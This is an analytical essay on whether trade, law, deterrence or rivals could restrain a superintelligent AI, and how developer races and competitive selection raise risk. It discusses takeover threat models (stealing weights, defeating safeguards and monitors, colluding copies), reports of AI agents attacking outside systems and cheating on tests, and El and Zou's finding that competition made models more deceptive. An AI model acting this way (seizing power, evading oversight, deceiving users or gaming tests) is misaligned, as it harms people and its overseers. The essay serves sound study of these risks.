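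Much of what a superintelligence might want, such as land, sunlight and zinc ore, exists whether or not anyone works. People can withhold only the labour of mining and refining the ore, which matters only to a system that cannot do that work itself. A strong enough party can also force people to produce. In the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium ruled from 1885 to 1908, agents took women hostage until the men of their villages brought in enough rubber.

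### When machines can replace people

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the system, they cannot leave, and the system is impatient. His model also assumes throughout that people do the producing. A post on the blog Marginal Revolution, *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025), welcomed the paper and complained that people who expect AI to cause doom rarely offer serious models. A model is useful partly because anyone can change an assumption and see what happens. The extension that follows, including its numbers, is not Thompson's.

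Suppose the system can take the 100 that people have and spend all of it on machines that use the same land and energy as people. It gains nothing in the first period and 50 in each later period, which at δ = 0.9 is worth 50 × 0.9/0.1 = 450. Restraint is still worth 300 and simply stealing everything is worth 190, so the system replaces people.

A more patient system now has more reason to replace people. With these numbers, stealing is best for a system whose discount factor is below about 0.71, replacement is best above that, and restraint is never best. Replacement beats restraint even though the machines produce only half as much as people do, because people keep 70 of the 100 they produce and machines keep nothing. At a discount factor of 0.9, replacement would beat taking 30 from people if machines brought in just 34 a period.

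Expensive machines protect people only from the less patient systems. If the machines cost 300, replacement is worth 250 at δ = 0.9, and the system chooses restraint again. At δ = 0.95, replacement is worth 750 and restraint 600, so it chooses replacement.

Some safety researchers have proposed making AI systems short-sighted, so that they have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because an impatient system would loot people instead of taxing them. He is right if the system depends on human output. But if it can replace people, a long view is more dangerous than a short one, and the case for short-sighted systems is stronger than his model implies.

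The extension assumes that the machines displace people. If there were enough unused land and energy for both, the system could spend 100 on machines and still take 30 a period from people. At δ = 0.9, this would be worth 300 from people plus 450 from machines, minus the 100 spent, or 650. The system would then do better to keep people and build elsewhere. So people might be safe until the only good sites left were the ones they occupied.

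Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient superintelligence that wants nothing from people but might harm them as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to do less damage, and that the worse the damage, the more reason they would have to find a way to pay. But having more reason to pay does not give people anything the system would accept.

### Comparative advantage

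Thompson uses comparative advantage to explain why a superintelligence would rely on human output. This is the principle that two parties can both gain by specialising even if one is better at everything. A superintelligence might be able to make zinc more efficiently than people but have better uses for its computing power, such as designing spacecraft. It would then leave zinc production to people, and so have an interest in keeping them productive.

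The forum post *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and trades it with the AI for two hamburgers, the person gets two hamburgers for the energy needed to make one, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20. Both gain, though the AI is 500 times more efficient at making videos and 2,000 times more efficient at making hamburgers.

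The AI saves 10 joules by this trade, but if it could seize the person's 10,000 joules, it could make 500 videos with them. Comparative advantage explains how two parties can best use the resources each already holds. It doesn't give the stronger party a reason to let the weaker one keep its share. Thompson's reply therefore works when the system cannot easily use people's land and energy for its own purposes, or when its losses from doing so would exceed its gains.

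Comparative advantage also does not guarantee that people can earn enough to live on. Horses presumably kept a comparative advantage over tractors in something, but most horses' work was no longer worth the cost of their feed. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960.

Economists who study automation disagree about how much human work would be worth. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that wages could rise forever if there were always enough tasks too complex for machines. Wages collapse if there is a limit to how complex a task people can do and machines reach it. In a 2025 model by Pascual Restrepo, wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), total wages in that model end up no lower than before, while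 labour's share of the economy shrinks towards zero. People could live well on a tiny share of an enormous economy if their property were secure. But a system deciding whether to rob them might then value their work much less than the land and energy they used.

Physical labour might keep its value for longer. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) starts from the observation that machines often need far more computing power for moving and handling objects, which people find easy, than for mathematics. If computing power is scarce and essential physical tasks need enough of it, people could keep doing those tasks for a long time. Thompson's argument could then still apply for as long as the scarcity lasted, though a superintelligence would have strong reasons to end the scarcity.

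*Some Simple Economics of AGI* disputes Restrepo's conclusion for a different reason. It argues that people will still have to decide what AI systems should do, check the results and accept liability for them. That may be true of an economy that serves human customers, but a misaligned superintelligence that wanted to make paperclips would not need a person to check them.

### Shared law

People with no work to sell could still live on what they owned if AI systems respected their property. The economist Robin Hanson argued in October 2009 that this respect for property matters more than whether the systems share human values. *Just whose side are you on, robo-traitor?* (2009), a sceptical reply on another blog, summed up his view as saying that people do not need good robots if they have law-abiding ones.

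Hanson compares a future with AI systems to moving abroad. Someone choosing a country would want to earn a living, buy good things cheaply and be safe from theft. They would not look for weak or stupid neighbours, or study surveys of their values. He thinks people should want AI systems as trading partners while the systems are not vastly more capable than they are. Later, when people have few useful skills left, they will be more like pensioners in a foreign country, who need the locals not to take their savings. He thinks people would be reasonably safe if AI systems kept the peace with them under the same law that the systems used among themselves.

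Hanson returns to the argument in *Chalmers Reply #2*, which responds to the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers had described an ideal in which people could prove that AI systems, and any systems they built, would always have certain benign values. Hanson thinks it is easier and safer to enforce contracts in which older generations pay younger ones to stay loyal in specific ways, and he sees many successful precedents in history.

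In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein give a formal version of the case for law, though they write mainly about AI systems of roughly human ability. They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. They first model a world without these rights, in which humans and AI systems each get a payoff of 3,000 if neither side attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and its victim gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, though both would prefer peace.

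A contract not to attack would not help, because a successful attacker would leave no court to hear the case. But courts could enforce smaller bargains, such as a new vaccine in exchange for computing time. If each side gains 3 from every bargain, after 1,667 bargains each will have gained more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade discourages violence, including a study that found less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other.

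Their calculation leaves out discounting, which they say would generally just mean that more bargains were needed, but this understates the problem. With a discount factor of δ, a gain of 3 every period forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At δ = 0.99 it is worth 300, and more bargains cannot raise that total. Growth could restore the result. If the gain from trade rose by 1 per cent each period, the total at δ = 0.99 would be about 30,000. Even then, a side that expected an attack would get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by keeping the peace, so contract rights can make peace stable in this model, but they leave mutual attack stable as well.

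Salib and Goldstein accept that the argument fails once people have nothing to offer. People could sell their land and other resources, but only until AI systems had bought it all. Hanson's pensioners are in this position from the start, so their safety depends on the systems' need for law among themselves. A system that helped rob people might worry that it would be the next victim, or that other systems would stop trusting it.

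*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects this reasoning. Nobody considers a farmer a thief for taking eggs from his hens, and AI systems could likewise respect one another's property while ignoring people's, as states have often done with the peoples they conquered. They might also be able to inspect one another's minds, and would then not need to judge a partner's honesty by how it treated people. The comparison with hens is imperfect because people will already hold legal title to nearly everything when such systems first appear, and the systems may begin by trading under existing law. It is much less certain that they would keep following that law once they no longer needed human partners.

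Superintelligent agents may also need law less than people do. The announcement of a University of Oxford lecture, *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), argues that law is valuable because people can process only so much information, are prone to favouritism and struggle to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without these limitations would have less reason to value governing by rules. *Superintelligence and Law* expects AI agents to use contracts and courts, but also to take on the work of writing and enforcing the law. They could then dispossess people without breaking any law. For example, an annual tax of 2 per cent on wealth would, in about 35 years, halve the savings of people who lived on their investment returns.

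## The case that far greater ability breaks the balance

Boycotts, trade and shared laws restrain an agent only if it has something to fear from the others or something to gain by dealing with them. Arbital's entry on corporations describes an agent that might have neither. The entry is unsigned, but it is probably by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the best-known pessimists about AI. Arbital had several contributors, but the forum LessWrong, which took over its pages in 2025, includes the entry in *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, a selection of writing from about 2015 to 2017.

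*Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a blog post replying to Ted Chiang, compares corporations with a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It grants that corporations and superintelligences might both pursue a single goal relentlessly and ignore everything else people value. But agents with equally narrow goals can differ greatly in how easily others can stop them.

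### Why others can keep up with a corporation

Arbital's example of Go in 2010 showed that size helps a company little when the work depends on one mind. Size helps far more when many people can share the work. For example, Boeing's best passenger aircraft is probably far better than any that one of its engineers could design alone. Arbital argues that corporate strategy is more like Go than aircraft design. A company is usually a worse strategist than its cleverest employee, and often worse than its chief executive.

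People can restrain companies partly because the managers are no cleverer than they are. A prosecutor doesn't have to match Boeing at designing aircraft, only to work out what its managers are doing. Companies also make mistakes that others can exploit. Volkswagen's software recognised the official laboratory test, but researchers at West Virginia University found the cars' high emissions by measuring them on the road.

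Arbital calls an agent instrumentally efficient, relative to people, if they can never find a better strategy for its goals than the one it is following. Corporations fall well short of this, since outsiders can often see what a company should have done. They also aren't single-minded. Staff will not do everything possible to keep a company alive, and executives facing competition are sometimes lazy. An instrumentally efficient opponent would make no mistakes that people could spot in advance, so the probability p that push-back succeeds would be lower.

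### What each difference does to restraint

The threshold for deterrence, G/(G + L), is only 0.2 when an agent stands to gain G = 100 and lose L = 400. A company that gets rid of a competitor gains at most a larger share of a market, but a superintelligence might gain everything its opponents own. If G rises to 10,000, the threshold is 10,000/10,400, or about 0.96, so push-back can fail no more than one time in 26. Five independent channels with a 5 per cent chance each give a combined chance of 23 per cent, and it would take 64 to reach 96 per cent.

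Greater speed mainly lowers p. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) explains that switches in computer chips flip far faster than neurons fire, so machines could in principle think thousands of times faster than people. If a regulator took 30 days to respond, a system running at a thousand times human speed would have the equivalent of 82 years to prepare.

An AI system might also improve its own algorithms. A company can reorganise its staff but can't change how their brains work, and Arbital notes that companies that try something similar tend to get bogged down in bureaucracy. An AI system that improved itself could make safeguards obsolete soon after people had tested them. It could also enlarge a single mind, whereas a company has to hire more people and get them to understand one another. On the earlier bell curve of human plans, where the best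 of a thousand plans averages about 165, a mind whose ordinary plans score 200 matches the best of about two million human plans.

Copying could reduce both p and L. According to Arbital, a superintelligence could run more and more copies of itself that cooperate perfectly, so no copy would inform on the others. *How to Count AIs* argues that the law must identify which AI caused a harm before it can hold anyone accountable, which is unusually hard when AI systems can copy, split and merge. Suppose a penalty would mean a loss of 400 for a company, but only 4 for an AI system because it shuts down just one of a hundred copies. With the original gain of 100, the threshold is 100/104, again about 0.96. Copying could therefore weaken deterrence as much as a hundredfold increase in the gain, without making the system any more intelligent.

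An AI system that needs no human staff also avoids the risk that an employee will report its crimes, and it doesn't have to share the gain with staff. If a crime requires the help of twenty employees, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 33 per cent. That would be enough to deter the company in the first example if a report always led to punishment.

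A company that defies a government can't outfight it, however clever its managers are, but a superintelligent system with few resources might overcome opponents with many. Arbital's examples are a system that works out how proteins fold and uses this to build its own organisms, one that develops nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of molecules), and one with superhuman skill at manipulating people. Such an advantage would raise G, and it would lower both p and L because opponents could no longer punish the system.

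The system might also use strategies that no human has imagined. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare a war between humanity and a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. Defenders can't block a method of attack they don't know about. They can still punish the attack afterward, but only if they discover it, identify the attacker and are still able to respond.

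### When the game stops repeating

Two parties who expect to keep dealing with each other can cooperate even though each could gain by cheating, because the victim can retaliate later. Game theorists study this with the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In one version, each player gets 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Suppose each player cooperates until the other cheats, then cheats forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. Cheating is worth 14, with 5 from the first round and a total of 9 from the later ones, so both players cooperate.

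Now suppose one player can destroy the other and use its resources, which bring in 4 a round. Doing so is worth 40, and the victim can't retaliate. Arbital concludes that an agent can ignore the repeated game "if you can simply disassemble the other agent" and use its atoms. In the ordinary game, only a player with a discount factor below 0.5 would cheat. Here patience doesn't protect the weaker player, because 4 a round is better than 3 at any discount factor.

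This conclusion depends on destruction bringing in enough and being likely enough to succeed. If the victim's resources brought in only 2 a round, the stronger player would do better to keep cooperating. If an attack failed and the players cheated each other forever afterwards, the attacker would get 1 a round, worth 10. With a probability r of success, attacking is worth 40r + 10(1 − r), which exceeds 30 only if r is above two-thirds.

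More opponents make success harder. If an agent had a 95 per cent chance of removing any one rival, and each attempt were independent, it would have only about a 60 per cent chance of removing all of ten rivals. Any survivor could retaliate. Arbital's argument therefore requires an agent that can remove all its significant opponents, or remove some without alerting the rest.

### How large the gap must be

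Some of these differences require little or no advantage in intelligence. Developers already run many copies of the same AI model, and a copy can work without a human colleague who might object to its work. Chips are already faster than neurons. A system that planned no better than a competent manager could have all three advantages over a human company. Its copies might still not cooperate perfectly, since they could receive different instructions or compete for resources. As long as the system needed people to build things and carry out repairs, some of those people could refuse.

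A moderate lead can also overcome superior numbers when the opponents are divided. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with fewer than two hundred men, although thousands of Inca soldiers were nearby. The Spaniards were no more intelligent than the Incas, but they had horses, steel and guns. A civil war had just divided the empire, and local peoples who resented Inca rule later helped the invaders. The example supports Arbital's point about material disadvantage, but it also suggests that united opponents who recognized the danger in advance would have been much harder to defeat.

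Inventing a new technology that overwhelms everybody requires a much larger gap in ability. Events since Arbital's entry give some reason for caution about its protein example. In 2020 the AI company DeepMind showed that its program AlphaFold could accurately predict the shapes of many proteins. Biologists have found it very useful, but it gave its owner no power over other companies or governments. Predicting a protein's shape is much easier than designing an organism that does what its designer wants, and building one requires a laboratory. A superintelligence might manage all of this, but predicting protein shapes would not be enough by itself.

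Unimagined strategies fall somewhere between these cases. Skilled chess players regularly surprise weaker ones without being vastly more intelligent. But a system would need a much larger advantage to find a strategy that works against every opponent and every safeguard. Arbital presents these differences as possible, not certain, and says the comparison with corporations fails to the extent that one accepts them.

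### Diminishing returns

Some writers doubt that intelligence far beyond the human level would bring proportionally more power. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that extra reasoning has diminishing returns because reliable information is limited. It cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that many practical tasks involve uncertainty that nobody can remove, so even very capable AI systems may not do them much better than human experts.

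Weather forecasting shows how better measurements can bring limited gains in prediction. If small errors in a forecast double every two days, halving the error in the initial measurements keeps the forecast useful for only two more days. Reducing the error a thousandfold adds about 20 days. A system planning a takeover would face a similar limit wherever its success depended on small details of how millions of people would react. It could not be certain of avoiding mistakes, so p would stay above zero.

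An agent in a contest needs only to predict better than its opponents. If its forecasts were useful 20 days further ahead than theirs, it could prepare for events they did not yet expect, even if its forecasts were imperfect. It might also choose plans that worked in many possible circumstances, so it had less to predict. Diminishing returns are a better argument against certain victory than against a large advantage, and an advantage could be enough to make attacking worthwhile. An agent that cares only about its average outcome, and would gain G = 10,000 from success and lose L = 400 from failure, will attack if it expects to succeed more than one time in 26.

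How far behind a rival would be also depends on how quickly returns diminish. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), conservatively estimates that effective computing power, which combines better chips, larger investments and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective computing power, a developer one year behind is only one step behind. If ability instead grows in proportion to computing power, the leader is ten times as capable. The report says that nobody can settle which pattern will hold, but that even a superintelligence would not be omnipotent.

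In chess, a disadvantage can be too large for ability to overcome. A program that beats every grandmaster from the normal starting position would lose to a good club player if it started with only its king and pawns. Arbital would answer that real conflicts have no fixed set of pieces, so a superintelligence could invent new ones, though it would then have to build them.

### Experiments and factories take time

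Thinking faster does not make cells grow faster or concrete set sooner. The United States spent most of its budget for the first atomic bombs on producing uranium and plutonium, and much less on designing the weapons. Kraus therefore doubts that a superintelligence could quickly develop something like the microscopic self-replicating factories that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, especially if it were only moderately superhuman.

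Kraus reports several answers from Yudkowsky and Soares. A superintelligence could simulate experiments instead of performing them, and learn more from data people have already collected. It could design technology with wide safety margins, so it would not have to resolve every uncertainty first. It could also use its first experiments to build faster laboratories.

These answers would matter more than raw speed. A ten-year weapons project might consist of four years of thinking followed by six years of experiments and construction. A system that thinks a thousand times faster would do the thinking in a day and a half, but the project would still take six years. If the system also needed only a tenth of the experiments and construction, it would finish in about seven months. A competitor or government would have to be careless to miss a secret weapons project for six years, but not to miss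 one for seven months.

The same limit applies to self-improvement. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) argues that the most important factor is the generation time, meaning the time an AI system takes to produce a better successor. He expects any period of faster-than-exponential progress to end once the generation time can't shrink further. But even a short period of such progress might let the leading system get well ahead of its rivals.

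Power also depends on more than intelligence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists autonomy, resources, delegated authority, coordination and the surrounding institutions and controls alongside cognitive ability. Kraus notes that people could stop the AI system at many points in the fictional takeover in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The system has to steal its own weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and later get access to biological laboratories. Better security against either step would make its plan harder, as would cheap AI monitors that read its memory and messages.

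Suppose a takeover requires six such steps, each with its own safeguard, and the safeguards work independently. To bring p to 0.96, each safeguard would need about a 42 per cent chance of stopping the system. That seems achievable against a clever human criminal. It would be harder against a system that could copy itself and look for weaknesses around the clock, and that might learn from defeating one safeguard how to defeat the next.

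### A rival with the same advantages

Nearly all of Arbital's comparisons are between a superintelligence and human organisations. Speed, copying and a workforce that never refuses would give one AI system little advantage over another that also had them. Kraus notes that there could be billions of highly capable AI agents by the time a superintelligence appears, and that they might resist any attempt by one agent to take over.

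Human organisations will also have their own AI systems. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, a forum post, counts an organisation's information technology as part of the organisation and argues that the combination has great optimisation power. By that measure, a corporation did become superhuman at Go. In 2016, six years after the date in Arbital's example, AlphaGo, a program made by Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. DeepMind did this by writing better software, which is closer to Arbital's single enlarged mind than to a larger team of Go players. A company that uses such software to fight a superintelligence must also be able to control the software.

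Equally capable rivals could restore deterrence even when the winner would take everything. Ten AI systems with equal shares of the world's resources would each hold back if an attacker's chance of being stopped were above 90 per cent. If each of the other nine has an independent 23 per cent chance of stopping the attacker, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 90 per cent, which is just enough to deter it. If the attacker is so far ahead that each rival's chance is only 5 per cent, the combined chance falls to about 37 per cent, and it attacks.

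Many independent rivals therefore help, but only if they are not too far behind. Genewein and colleagues expect AI abilities that are expensive today to become cheap and widely available, but they make an exception for adversarial situations, where only the most advanced models may be good enough. Cheaper models could still help by watching for thefts or checking suspicious orders for biological materials, since these jobs don't require outthinking an opponent at everything.

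Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep the other AI agents on humanity's side, so the agents might agree among themselves and leave people out. Kraus answers that alignment may be easier than they think and might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. In the example of ten systems, an attacker that won over six of its nine rivals would leave three to oppose it. If each of the three had a 23 per cent chance of stopping the attack, together they would have about a 54 per cent chance. If the seven allies divided everything equally, each would gain about 0.43 of a share and risk the one it already had. The attack would then be worthwhile only if the chance of being stopped was below 30 per cent, so the remaining three could deter even this alliance.

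## The case that competition makes AI systems more dangerous

In most of the examples so far, adding rivals either made an AI system easier to deter or changed little, but some writers think rivalry is itself the main danger. Developers afraid of falling behind may neglect safety work. Competition may also spread the AI systems that win, even if they win by deceiving people. Companies and governments may replace people with AI to keep up with their rivals, until they no longer need people and have little reason to treat them well. All of this could happen without any AI system planning to seize power.

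### The race between developers

Suppose two AI developers are competing for a prize worth 100. If both are careful or both hurry, each has an even chance of winning. If only one hurries, it wins 80 per cent of the time. But each developer that hurries adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that makes the prize worthless. If both are careful, each can expect 50. If only one hurries, it can expect 0.9 × 80 = 72, and its careful rival can expect 0.9 × 20 = 18. If both hurry, each can expect 0.8 × 50 = 40. Each developer does better by hurrying, whatever the other does, so both hurry and end up worse off than if both had been careful.

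With these odds of winning, each developer does better by hurrying until that adds 37.5 percentage points to the chance of disaster. At 30 points each, both would still hurry, although disaster would then be more likely than not. The calculation leaves out everyone else's losses and treats a disaster as no worse for the developers than losing the race. If a disaster would leave each of them a further 100 worse off, the limit falls to about 17 points. A developer that takes the danger seriously therefore has more reason to hold back, but if it does, it will probably lose to a less worried rival that hurries.

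Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the leading AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma. It reports that OpenAI researchers signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". One of them, Leo Gao, wrote that people can survive only if they coordinate to slow the race.

Anthropic's safety policy shows how competition can change what a developer is willing to promise. In September 2023 the company pledged to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would end up leading the field, and the more careful ones would find it harder to study safety at the frontier. According to PC Gamer, the company's chief science officer, Jared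 Kaplan, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic now commits to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until its own protections are as good as theirs. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. But neither commitment covers the ordinary race, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless.

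Williams and Freund argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that the change was smaller than it looked. The original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and a later version let it do so whenever a competitor was about to reach a dangerous level of ability without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already doubted that the company would ever pause. They also point out that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached such a level, because doing so would trigger expensive precautions. They still worry that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

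Competition also had some good effects. Anthropic (2026), in its own account of the revision, says it had hoped to start a "race to the top", in which companies would copy one another's safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt broadly similar policies within months, and Williams and Freund count eleven companies that followed. These policies later influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union. But Anthropic had been able to maintain its existing safeguards by itself. It could not protect its models from the most capable government hackers without help, and it no longer promises protections on that scale unless others adopt them too. Rivals seem more willing to copy a precaution when it is a small burden than when it could make them lose the race.

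Governments face the same temptation. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race between the United States and China would encourage both to relax their safety rules. At most one country could win, and both would suffer if the winner lost control of its superintelligence. The paper also warns that a race could lead to war. It finds that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so the United States might provoke the race it fears.

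### Calls to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei called for a voluntary slowdown, at least among American developers. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports that Elon Musk approved, and that Sam Altman agreed to another of Amodei's recommendations, letting independent auditors monitor safety at OpenAI. Amodei thinks a slower pace would leave more resources for running AI systems competently. That summer, Anthropic's models, which had been told they were in a simulation, had attacked outside computer systems after a contractor left them connected to the internet.

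He also argues that the companies would need at least a waiver from competition law, because the authorities might otherwise treat a joint slowdown as collusion. Felstead (2026) had raised the same problem in June in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. An agreement to delay new products resembles a cartel agreement, and good intentions may not excuse it. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a professional engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. Competition law, which is meant to protect customers, can therefore stop companies from agreeing to compete more safely.

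Sceptics suspect that the leading companies want protection from competitors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says they can slow down without anyone's approval. Aidan Gomez, founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, asks why a few dominant firms should set the world's safety standards. President Trump said only China would gain from a slowdown.

Sacks is right that no law forbids a company from slowing down on its own. But in the two-developer example, a company that slowed down while its rival hurried would expect 18 instead of 40. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

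The suspicion is more convincing when the proposal is a permanent rule. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed compulsory outside testing of models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and said the government should be able to block those that were too dangerous. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares rules of this kind to letting makers of new drugs design an approval process so expensive that generic drugs never reach the market. A testing programme that cost $50 million a year would take half the revenue of a company earning $100 million, but a thousandth of the revenue of one earning $50 billion. The computing threshold would exempt many small developers, but not those trying to catch up with the leaders.

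A slowdown that bound every developer equally would tend to preserve the current ranking, which suits the leaders, while one that bound only the leaders could let smaller companies catch up. The leaders may be sincere about the danger and still prefer the version that suits them, so their motives are a reason to examine the terms of a slowdown but are little evidence of how large the risk is.

### What competition selects

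Even if no developer neglected safety, competition could affect which AI systems spread. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that evolution can occur in any population, living or not, whose members vary, pass on their traits, and spread more or less widely depending on those traits. AI systems meet all three conditions because developers make many versions, build new ones from old ones, and keep those that do best.

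*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) calls a trait selfish if it expands the influence of AI systems at people's expense. An AI system can have such a trait without selfish motives. For example, it might help researchers build systems that are more intelligent but harder for people to understand. If customers preferred the more intelligent systems, people would gradually lose the ability to check how AI systems worked.

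A small commercial advantage can be enough to make dishonest AI agents the majority. Suppose one agent in a hundred hides its mistakes, and in each generation developers make 10 per cent more copies of each such agent than of each honest one, because customers think it is more reliable. The agents that hide their mistakes would outnumber the honest ones after 49 generations, or about four years if each generation lasted a month. If inspectors withdrew more than one in eleven of them in each generation, they would become rarer. But this assumes that inspection doesn't favour the agents that hide their mistakes best, and in practice those are the ones inspectors would tend to miss.

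People choose which AI systems to copy, so the process is closer to breeding than to evolution in the wild. This kind of selection protects people only from the faults they notice and care about. Breeding turned wolves into animals that mostly get on well with people, but breeders who selected dogs for their looks also produced pugs and bulldogs that struggle to breathe.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether competition for an audience makes language models less truthful. The title refers to a Scott Alexander essay in which the god Moloch stands for competition that makes everyone sacrifice what they value. El and Zou had two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay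 truthful.

The model wrote two versions of a message about each product, candidate or article. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, played twenty people with different personalities, who commented on the versions and chose one. El and Zou then trained the first model to produce messages like the one most of the twenty preferred. In a second method, which won slightly more contests on average, they also trained it to predict the comments. Afterwards a more capable model, GPT-4o, checked messages about new products, candidates and articles for false claims and other harms.

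The table gives the results of the second method. Each trained model competed against its untrained version, so a result of 50 per cent would mean training made no difference. Deceptive messages are misleading product claims in the sales task and disinformation in the other two.

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
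| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases. One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. Another changed a bombing's reported death toll from at least 78 to 80. On social media, Qwen's rate of disinformation nearly tripled, but Llama's fell by more than a quarter. Most of the absolute changes are small. Llama's sales training, for example, added about one misleading pitch in 300. The paper's abstract makes the changes seem larger because it gives relative increases, and it sometimes pairs the gain from one model or training method with the harm from another.

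Training seems to have made Llama more persuasive in general and slightly less accurate. Lying probably doesn't explain its extra sales, because even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, that would account for only 0.3 of the 5.9 percentage points it gained. This raises a different worry, that a developer training a model for sales might not notice that it was also training it to be dishonest.

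The results also depended on the simulated audience. When El and Zou described the audience members by age, income and similar facts instead of by personality, misleading sales claims and populist rhetoric still increased, but election disinformation did not change on average. They also had real people compare product descriptions written by the trained and untrained versions of Llama. The trained version won 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent, so the training also made it more persuasive to human readers.

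But neither the human readers nor the simulated shoppers ever received the goods, and no competitor pointed out the false claims. The experiment shows what can happen when AI systems compete for approval and no one challenges their claims. El and Zou accept that real users might know enough to penalise fabrications. OpenAI's training service also rejected their election task, though it had no comparable rule against training for sales or social media.

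Training can reward misconduct even when there are no customers. Earlier in 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Hindustan Times, they seem to have done so partly because they had cheated on a test during training and nobody had caught them.

### When institutions stop needing people

Competition could also harm people through AI systems that do exactly what their owners ask. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) observes that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well now. People steer these institutions deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But the institutions also depend on people's work, and Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may protect people even more than their deliberate choices do.

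Competition would push companies to replace people with AI systems, including the staff who review those systems' decisions. Suppose every company in an industry makes a profit of 4 per cent of its costs, and human review of AI decisions accounts for 5 per cent of those costs. If most companies drop the review and cut their prices to match, any company that keeps it will lose money. Its managers may believe that human review is valuable and still have to choose between dropping it and going out of business. As more companies replace workers, people earn less, so they have less influence as customers. In the United States, wages and other payments for work have made up about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy.

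Governments would come under similar pressure from rival states. They now depend on people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the police and army. Suppose a government collects 80 from taxes on people's work and 20 from AI companies, and would gain the equivalent of 20 by cancelling elections. If a successful general strike would cost it the 80 and prevent the gain, a 20 per cent chance of one is enough to deter it. If automation then doubles its revenue, with 10 coming from people and 190 from AI companies, a successful strike would cost it only 10 in taxes, and the government would be much harder to restrain because the chance of success would have to be 67 per cent.

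Kulveit and colleagues compare governments that don't need their citizens' taxes or work to states funded by oil revenue, which can ignore their citizens. Norway is an encouraging exception, because it has remained a stable democracy since it found oil. But Norway still taxes its citizens heavily and needs their work, so it doesn't show that democracy would survive if a government needed neither.

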